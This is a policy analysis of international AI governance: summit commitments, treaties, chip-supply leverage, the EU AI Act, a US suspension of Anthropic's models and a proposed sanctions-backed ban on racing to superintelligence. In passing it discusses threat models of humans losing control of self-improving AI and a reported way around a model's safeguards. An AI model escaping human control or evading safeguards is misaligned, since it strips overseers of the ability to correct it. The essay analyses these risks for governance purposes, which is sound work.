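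The governments in Seoul made one fairly specific promise, which was to work on shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added protections. One possible threshold was the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Governments were to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but neither the Paris declaration nor the New Delhi one contained any thresholds. This is the clearest example of a summit commitment that did not change conduct. Britain and the United States had both changed governments since Seoul, which partly explains the failure, but the other signatories did not produce thresholds without them, and companies continued to set their own.

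### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They included the main American developers, China's Zhipu AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

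The promise to publish safety frameworks clearly changed what companies did. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the Seoul summit. By March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published theirs within days of the February deadline. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the commitment. By METR's count, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one a month after the deadline.

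Publishing a framework is much easier than obeying it, and each company can rewrite its own. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments set no deadline for publishing safety information, so nobody could settle the dispute. Outsiders still struggle to check whether companies comply. In a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's work on the company's safety methods.

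Several developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has since found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

### The military AI summits

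The Netherlands began a parallel series of summits on military AI in 2023, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Under the summits' texts, armed forces should obey humanitarian law and keep humans involved when they use AI, but nobody can enforce the texts.

About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two texts. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present did so, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Both countries also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, Ariga (2026) writes that some of the other governments held back because they feared that restraint would put them behind their rivals. Others were unsure where they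 would stand with Washington or Beijing, and did not want to endorse principles that might later offend either.

American policy suggests that the earlier texts had little influence on the United States, which had endorsed both. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon orders the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Ariga. This does not necessarily break humanitarian law, but it is hard to reconcile with the careful testing that the REAIM process recommends. A previous administration had endorsed the texts, and because they were voluntary, its successor did not have to withdraw from them before changing policy.

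In the same month as the Spanish summit, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to remove safeguards from its models. The government banned the company's products, but according to Ariga, American forces still used its Claude model in strikes on Iran. The supplier's refusal did not keep its technology out of a war, and a summit declaration would probably have had less effect.

Horowitz and Kahn advise middle powers to continue anyway, and not to worry much about whether the two great powers take part. They argue that most armed forces want practical help with using AI safely, which UN talks about prohibitions don't provide. This seems right for the members' own armies. For example, South Korea and Spain could agree on how to test software that identifies targets, and both would benefit even if the United States ignored the test. But this would be a more modest project than the one the Netherlands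 began, which both great powers supported in 2023.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which is also non-binding.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe adopted the first international treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, whose 46 members include Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed the treaty on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

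The convention requires its parties to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain when one harms their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though each government makes that judgement for itself.

The treaty has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing might interfere with people's rights. Public authorities have to follow the treaty's rules, but governments can either apply those rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The United States and other countries wanted this flexibility during the negotiations.

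These exemptions exclude much of what matters most in frontier AI from the treaty. If a company secretly used an unreleased model to design its successor, the work would probably be exempt as research. Even if it weren't, the company's government might have chosen not to apply the treaty's rules to private firms.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. This is a low requirement that no outsider can block, yet no signatory ratified the treaty in its first year. The exemption for companies secured the United States' signature, but the country has not ratified the treaty and so is not bound by it. A coalition that weakens a text to suit a great power should, if it can, make the concession depend on that power's ratification.

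### The Safety Report and the UN panel

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations.

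The report is useful in practice because it lets people who disagree about policy start from the same account of the evidence. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a conditional treaty, relies on the report to describe loss of control, noting that experts disagree about how likely this is but that some believe it could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". A treaty's supporters are more persuasive if they can cite a document that 30 governments helped to oversee. However, the United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, so even agreement about the evidence has become harder to maintain.

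The UN then set up a scientific body open to all its members. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while China and many American allies voted in favour. If the appointments had required consensus, the United States could have blocked them.

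The UN process reaches countries that the summits mostly left out. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) similarly finds that only a few states take part continuously in the main forums.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary report. The panel had counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and at company level. The panel also covered subjects that get less attention at safety summits, such as sexual deepfakes and the environmental cost of data centres.

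The main proposal in Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives instead of creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports this but accepts that it cannot bind the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested a more specific goal for 2027, "minimum viable interoperability", in which countries would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents.

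A common form for recording AI incidents could be useful. Suppose a chatbot helped users in Brazil, Japan and Kenya break into bank accounts. If Brazil recorded this as fraud, Japan as a security flaw and Kenya not at all, nobody would notice that the same model was involved. A common form would fix that, and the great powers would not have to sign anything. So far, the Dialogue has produced a proposal but no change in conduct.

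### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants that year's summit to agree on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the UN in September 2026, hours after President Trump had rejected international control of AI there (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports both speeches). On 30 November Burnham gave MPs the outline of a "Manchester Compact" with four subjects:

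- Humans keep control of AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and developers keep it away from bad actors.

The third is the most demanding, because Burnham suggested that the experts could work inside the AI companies. He also read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami this December, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham hopes for agreement in November 2027 but accepts that governments may need to act sooner.

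MPs also asked whether Britain would pass its own AI law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated common international principles should come first. He told MPs that these would mean governments were "all talking the same language", and that some people in the AI companies, worried about the pace of development, had themselves said intervention was needed. The article adds that an agreement could give countries a common basis for further rules on developers that work in several of them. A British law written first might have to change if the G20 later agreed on something different.

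We don't find this order convincing. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other developers sell to British customers, so a British law would affect several frontier companies immediately. It could give the AI Security Institute the right to inspect models, which is roughly what everyone else would be asked to accept under the third principle. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. A parliamentary committee again called for legislation in September 2026, but the government has set no date for it. Other countries may reasonably wonder why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not yet required at home.

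The choice of forum is a further problem because the G20 normally works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. The Johannesburg declaration, which other members adopted without the United States, called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI. But the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* points out that G20 declarations aren't binding. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable.

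Britain therefore has to decide whose support to seek first. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. This fits what Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April about working with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. She added that this cooperation would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published by Chatham House in December, warns that Britain's G20 plan needs both the United States and China.

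The two pieces of advice are compatible only if Washington and Beijing can accept the middle powers' text. Britain has so far leaned towards the great powers. It did not join the Norwegian and Finnish appeal in September, although Germany, Canada and Ireland did. Burnham was criticised for this and replied that his G20 plan could include proposals like Norway's, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report on his UN speech.

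Britain could combine the two approaches by drafting the compact with the countries behind that appeal and then negotiating it in the G20. If the United States or Russia refused, the others could still adopt it, as they did with the Johannesburg declaration. The draft should also contain numbers, because "quick to report incidents" could mean three days or three months. A promise without a date can lead to disputes, as it did between Google and the British parliamentarians.

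### Whether voluntary rules lead to binding ones

Voluntary rules can make binding ones easier to agree on by giving governments a text to copy. After Chernobyl, states took only five months to agree on conventions on nuclear emergencies, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985. Few governments had paid much attention to those guidelines before the accident.

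The voluntary commitments made at the Seoul summit may have done something similar. Sixteen months later, in September 2025, California, where most of the leading developers are based, passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Three companies already had such frameworks before Seoul, so the summit was not the only source of the idea. But by the time California acted, most of the developers concerned had published one, so the law required little that they had not already promised. Anthropic supported it. The EU's AI Act also led to a code of practice with a similar requirement.

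The opposite worry is that voluntary texts let governments look busy while they put off legislation. Britain is the best evidence. It hosted the first summit and has one of the best government teams for testing models, yet three years later it still has no law on frontier AI and is seeking another set of principles. Signing several such texts may also make it harder for a government to argue later that a particular system should not exist. Natorski finds that international texts usually treat the spread of AI as inevitable and pair every risk with an opportunity.

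Both accounts seem partly right. Whether a voluntary promise leads to law depends mainly on how specific it is and whether anyone with legal power takes it up. Seoul asked companies for a document by a set date, a request that legislators could easily turn into law. The military summits asked armed forces to behave responsibly, which gave legislatures little to copy. The Manchester Compact could avoid this problem if its signatories promised to bring a bill on incident reporting to their own parliaments by the end of 2028. The promise would not be binding, but everyone could see which governments had kept it.

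## Gaining influence through chips, markets and access to models

On AI, some middle powers have something to withhold from the United States, whereas the campaign against landmines could only embarrass it. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea supply equipment and parts that every American frontier developer needs, and few developers want to lose the EU market. In principle, governments could make access to these supplies or that market depend on accepting a rule. But these countries also need things from the United States, which can usually cut off its supplies faster than they can cut off theirs.

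### The chip supply chain

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, as Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) notes. Chipmakers print coarser layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, most of which also come from ASML. Japanese companies dominate the markets for photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer, and for the machines that apply it. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia and others design. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those processors.

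Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning so few suppliers control it that they can restrict everyone downstream. The shares in the table are approximate and mostly date from 2025.

| Stage | Share of world supply | What the government can withhold | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | All EUV machines, over 90 percent of advanced DUV | Export licences for machines and parts | American components, including the EUV light source |
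| Japanese materials and tools | About 90 percent of photoresist and of coating machines | Licences for chemicals and 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Dependence on American defence, and customers who can develop substitutes |
| Taiwanese fabrication | About 70 percent of contract chipmaking, 90 percent of the most advanced chips | Permits for listed technology and listed buyers | American arms, tools and design software |
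| South Korean memory | About 80 percent of high-bandwidth memory | Licences for strategic goods and "national core technologies" | An American competitor, Micron, and Korean factories in China that need American permission |

The Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their export rules in 2023 to support American policy towards China. Countries have had less success using chips for their own purposes. In 2019 Japan restricted sales of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office there, but suspended the limits within days.

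Any one of these four governments could seriously disrupt the production of AI chips, so a coalition would add little blocking power. It would mainly help by spreading the harm from retaliation across its members. If the Netherlands acted alone, the United States could put tariffs on Dutch goods and offer Japan better terms. This would be harder if all four announced the same condition on the same day.

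### How American rules reach foreign factories

Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States can require a licence for some foreign goods made with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, and chip designers rely on American software. In 2020 the United States used such a rule to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, one of TSMC's largest customers. In December 2024 it similarly restricted the sale of South Korean memory to China.

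The United States had mostly left export controls on ASML's machines to the Dutch government, but this may change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, describes the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both American parties introduced in April. It would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own controls on their equipment. It could do so on the basis that a machine contains American technology, software or components, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, but China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales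 is at risk.

The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the United States should not decide export policy for Dutch companies. But EconoTimes reports that if the bill becomes law, the government would ask the United States not to apply it. That is a mild response from the country with the strongest chokepoint in the industry. The government is also working with Germany, France and the European Commission, which might give it more leverage.

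Dependence on the United States for defence limits Japan, South Korea and Taiwan more than trade law does. The United States has about 80,000 troops in Japan and South Korea and is Taiwan's main source of weapons. A Taiwanese government that withheld chips from American companies would endanger the relationship it relies on to deter an invasion. A rule on AI testing is probably not a good enough reason to take that risk.

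### The European market

The EU's influence comes from its customers, because its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

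These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for neglecting them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a separate set of rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, but they kept the dates for general-purpose models. The Commission has therefore had its main powers over frontier developers for only four months, too short a time to show whether it would use them against a large American company.

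A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code sets deadlines, which the Seoul commitments lacked. For example, a developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report one that seriously harms someone's health.

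Supporters of the Act hope for a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for companies applying EU rules everywhere because a single standard is cheaper than several. This happens with only some products. Apple gave all its new iPhones the charging port that EU law required, since designing two phones would have been wasteful. But when another EU law made Apple accept rival app stores, it allowed them only in Europe, because limiting them by region took little more than a software setting.

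Frontier AI has some features of both cases. A developer trains a model once, so it would be expensive to make a European version with different training data or better protection against theft. If EU rules improve the data or the protection, everyone benefits. But a company can easily report incidents only to the EU, or switch off a feature there. It can also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta partly did when it excluded people and companies based there from the licence for its Llama 4 models.

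So far there is little evidence of a worldwide effect on frontier AI. Several signatories were publishing safety frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires similar documents. Researchers could look for a clearer sign, such as a developer that adopted a new test shortly before August 2026 and then used it on models it didn't sell in Europe.

American pressure on EU technology rules has been fairly constant. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations. That December his trade office named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that could face restrictions in response to EU digital rules. The delay to the high-risk rules may reflect both this pressure and requests from European industry. ASML, Mistral and Airbus were among the companies that called for a two-year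 pause in July 2025.

The EU's 2023 anti-coercion law lets it restrict trade, including exports, if a qualified majority of its members agree that a foreign government is using economic pressure to change EU policy. The law might apply if the United States withheld chips to make the EU drop the AI Act, and the EU could then restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. It would not cover a European campaign to impose AI rules on others.

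### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

In early June 2026 Anthropic said it would give governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Within two weeks the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the technique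 had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government first let a select group of approved organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

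Washington does not seem to have been trying to coerce its allies. It asked them for nothing, and American customers lost access too. Anthropic's older models also kept working, so most users could switch to a slightly worse model. But the episode showed how quickly the government could act. One letter took effect the same evening, without a vote in Congress or consultation with the fifteen partner countries. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release.

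A chip supplier cannot retaliate that quickly. A hospital that had built its records system around Fable would have lost access to Fable before the weekend, but American developers would still have all their chips if ASML stopped shipping machines tomorrow.

### The price of staying connected

One response is for countries to make themselves useful to the United States. The American-led Pax Silica pact covers AI supply chains from minerals to models and had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings thinks the pact can help protect members from Chinese pressure but also serves American interests in the competition with China.

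A draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August suggests what the United States might expect in return. Under the draft, members of Pax Silica could not also take part in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover projects that middle powers start among themselves. It might cover a coalition for AI safety rules, if the United States decided those rules conflicted with its expectations. The letter is undated, and it is unclear whether the State Department will send it.

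Forethought, a research group, recommends that democratic middle powers help the United States beat China and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. Chatham House similarly suggests offering specialised capabilities to AI companies in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. It cites the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to obtain advanced models and huge data centres. But it warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

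These bargains may be sensible, but they would not produce a norm. A government can't easily use the same chokepoint to demand both access to stronger models and limits on them. If Japan offered its photoresist in return for guaranteed access to Mythos, it would have little left to offer in return for outside testing, and it would also help one side go faster. A coalition could reduce this conflict by asking for a form of access that serves both purposes, such as letting its own experts test each model eight weeks before release.

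Brookings argues that middle powers should not use the supply chain as a threat. It wants them to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides, because open pressure would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. In a confrontation, the United States could attach conditions to chip sales or cloud contracts, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. This advice seems right for everyday diplomacy, but a chokepoint in the supply chain encourages restraint only if the other side believes that the country controlling it might use it.

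### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much all this matters depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, consider how fast the best AI improves and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning how far the leading models are ahead of cheap substitutes such as open-source ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios. The scenario names are Carnegie's, and the judgements about leverage in the last column are ours.

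| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What it would mean for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chip suppliers matter most. Threats to close a market are weak, because few countries would give up the best models |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | A cut-off hurts less, but rules on a dozen companies miss many capable developers |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The United States can sell access by rank, but others have time to build a bargaining position |
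| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Market rules work well, because customers can easily replace a supplier that refuses them |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds advanced systems that others can't copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access to its best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the events of June as an early version of this. They expect American security agencies to push for tighter limits as models become more useful for cyberattacks and war.

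AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds a reason why access might stay open. If AI is valuable mainly for military purposes, a great power can keep its models to itself and still benefit from them. If the value is mainly economic, the models have to spread through the economy, and ideally to allies, to be worth much. American companies would then lobby against restricting access.

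Progress in 2026 has been fast, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the American ones. That puts the world somewhere between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die. The difference matters to a coalition because a gap of a few months makes a cut-off bearable today but could be decisive if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors.

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those most dangerous for middle powers. But chokepoints take a long time to build. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors decades before anyone needed AI chips. A country that starts now may have nothing to bargain with until the 2030s, so to gain this leverage the coalition mostly has to recruit countries that already have a chokepoint.

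### Building a frontier model together

A coalition could also try to end its dependence by building its own frontier AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025), Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers" pool their computing power, data and researchers. Otherwise, they argue, these countries will be dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems and weak if they don't. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and hope that an inspiring project could bring some of them home. They would model the project on Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

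The blueprint argues that existing and planned computing power in these countries is probably enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but accepts that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, has estimated the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, while five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion in 2026. CERN runs on less than $2 billion a year, so governments' support for it is weak evidence that they would pay for this.

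Leicht thinks several of these options probably won't happen, according to Reed's (2026) summary of the interview in which he discussed them. Earlier that year, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings also wants a joint effort, but in industrial AI for places such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where customers care who controls the system. It thinks even this would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

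AI projects depend on chips as well as money. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. A multinational laboratory would probably also have to buy American chips, at least at first, and the United States could refuse to license their export.

A shared laboratory would help a coalition that wants rules mainly by giving it a concession to offer, such as accepting inspectors if the United States and China did the same. Its members would also have engineers who knew which tests were practical. But a third serious competitor might make the race worse, and governments that had spent $500 billion would be reluctant to slow down. The founding agreement could address this, for example by requiring the laboratory to follow every limit the coalition asks others to accept.

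### What a six-month lithography suspension would do

Suppose the Netherlands, with EU support, stopped all lithography sales and servicing outside the EU on 1 January 2027. Sales and servicing would resume after six months, or earlier if the United States and China accepted independent testing of frontier models. The suspension would have to cover Taiwan and South Korea, because most American AI chips and their memory are made there.

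In July ASML (2026) planned to raise its yearly capacity by 30 percent for 2027, from about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines (the most advanced DUV type). Half a year of production would then be about 42 EUV and 85 DUV machines. Chipmakers will probably own close to 400 EUV machines by the end of 2026, so losing half a year of EUV production would leave them with about a tenth fewer than expected.

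None of this would stop any training run in the first half of 2027. Data centres would keep the chips they had, and factories would keep using the machines already installed. A new machine takes months to install and adjust, and turning a wafer into finished chips takes about three months more. The shortage would therefore appear around the end of 2027, well after the suspension had ended. AI computing power would still grow, but more slowly for a while.

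Stopping servicing would have an earlier effect, because the machines need spare parts and specialist engineers. It is hard to say how much earlier, since chipmakers have their own technicians and stocks of parts. If the share of machines in working order fell steadily from 100 percent to 70 percent over the six months, factories would lose 15 percent of their output for that period, or about four weeks' worth. That would reduce the supply of chips for phones, cars and medical equipment as well as AI. Chipmakers would probably give the remaining capacity to their most profitable customers, which are currently AI companies.

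ASML would be the first to lose revenue. It sold €11.7 billion of goods and services in the third quarter of 2026 and made €5 billion in profit (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). It expects sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion in the fourth quarter (金融界, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*, 2026). At that rate, six months without sales would cost it about €29 billion in revenue. It might recover much of this later, because it already expects demand to exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI demand*, 2026) and nobody else sells EUV machines.

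TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would suffer next, and the American developers last. The coalition would want nearly the reverse order. China would lose DUV machines and repairs but not EUV machines, which it doesn't have. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that the MATCH Act would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster, and a Dutch suspension would give them the same incentive.

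The United States could respond within days. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, so an American export ban could stop it from building new EUV machines even after the Dutch government changed its mind. The United States could also switch off its best AI models in Europe, as it did in June. We think a Dutch suspension would be more likely to end in retreat than in a testing agreement, unless an AI disaster had already made the American public want such an agreement.

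A condition on new sales would be less disruptive, because no factory would have to stop. The Dutch government could license an EUV machine only if the buyer agreed to report, once a year, every customer that had bought more than 10,000 AI chips. TSMC would dislike disclosing this, and the United States might object. But the coalition would then know roughly who had enough chips to train a frontier model, and it would need that information to check any rule on training.

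## Threatening sanctions to stop a race to superintelligence

A Dutch suspension of chipmaking machine exports would probably fail, partly because one small country would face most of the retaliation. The most ambitious proposal for middle powers tries to solve this problem through a draft agreement under which many countries would jointly penalise anyone who tried to build superintelligence. The penalties would start with trade restrictions and end, in extreme cases, with force. The countries would not wait for the United States or China to agree.

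### The Vassal's Wager

The reasoning behind the draft comes from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team. The paper assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research itself. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead could only grow. The paper predicts that the superpowers will race for a permanent advantage unless an international agreement stops them. It predicts that the race would end with one country dominating all the others, humans losing control of the AI and possibly dying out, or a country that is about to lose attacking the leader.

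Middle powers lack the resources to win this race. Suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands could delay it, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. The paper describes that threat as unreliable, because it is hard to define which AI project would justify a nuclear attack and there is no smaller step to take first.

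That leaves what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. For Japan, for example, the wager succeeds only if the United States builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and then respects Japan's sovereignty even though nobody could force it to. If, for illustration, each of these had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about 41 percent of the time. Forethought recommends a bargain of this kind, with middle powers keeping nuclear forces that could survive a first strike as a safeguard.

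The argument relies heavily on the leader's advantage growing without limit. The paper acknowledges that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research. In that case, siding with the United States might carry only the usual risks of an alliance.

### What members would have to do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that members control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. It cites as a precedent the chemical weapons ban, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. A country could avoid the restrictions by joining and accepting inspections.

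Penalties would increase as a country did more dangerous AI research without inspection. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance which penalty follows which breach, and all would impose it at the same time. The target would know what to expect and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.

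For the most dangerous research, the agreement would go beyond trade measures. Members would recognise this research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and any of them could then claim a right to use force in self-defence.

The drafters hope never to impose the sanctions. Each new member would make it costlier to stay outside, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated. Some theory suggests that a superpower could accept a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, finds that a moratorium is in a state's interest if it expects the harm from losing control of superintelligence to outweigh the gain from winning the race. It also finds that cooperation is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. Sanctions would make racing more expensive, but they would do little to reduce the winner's advantage if that advantage is permanent dominance.

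### Which coalitions would pass the threshold

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without antagonising a superpower over penalties too weak to work. The table uses 2024 World Bank figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Coalition | Share of GDP | Share of population | Result |
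|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17% | 6% | Fails on both |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Passes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada | 28% | 9% | Fails on population |
| India, Indonesia, Brazil | 7% | 24% | Fails on GDP |
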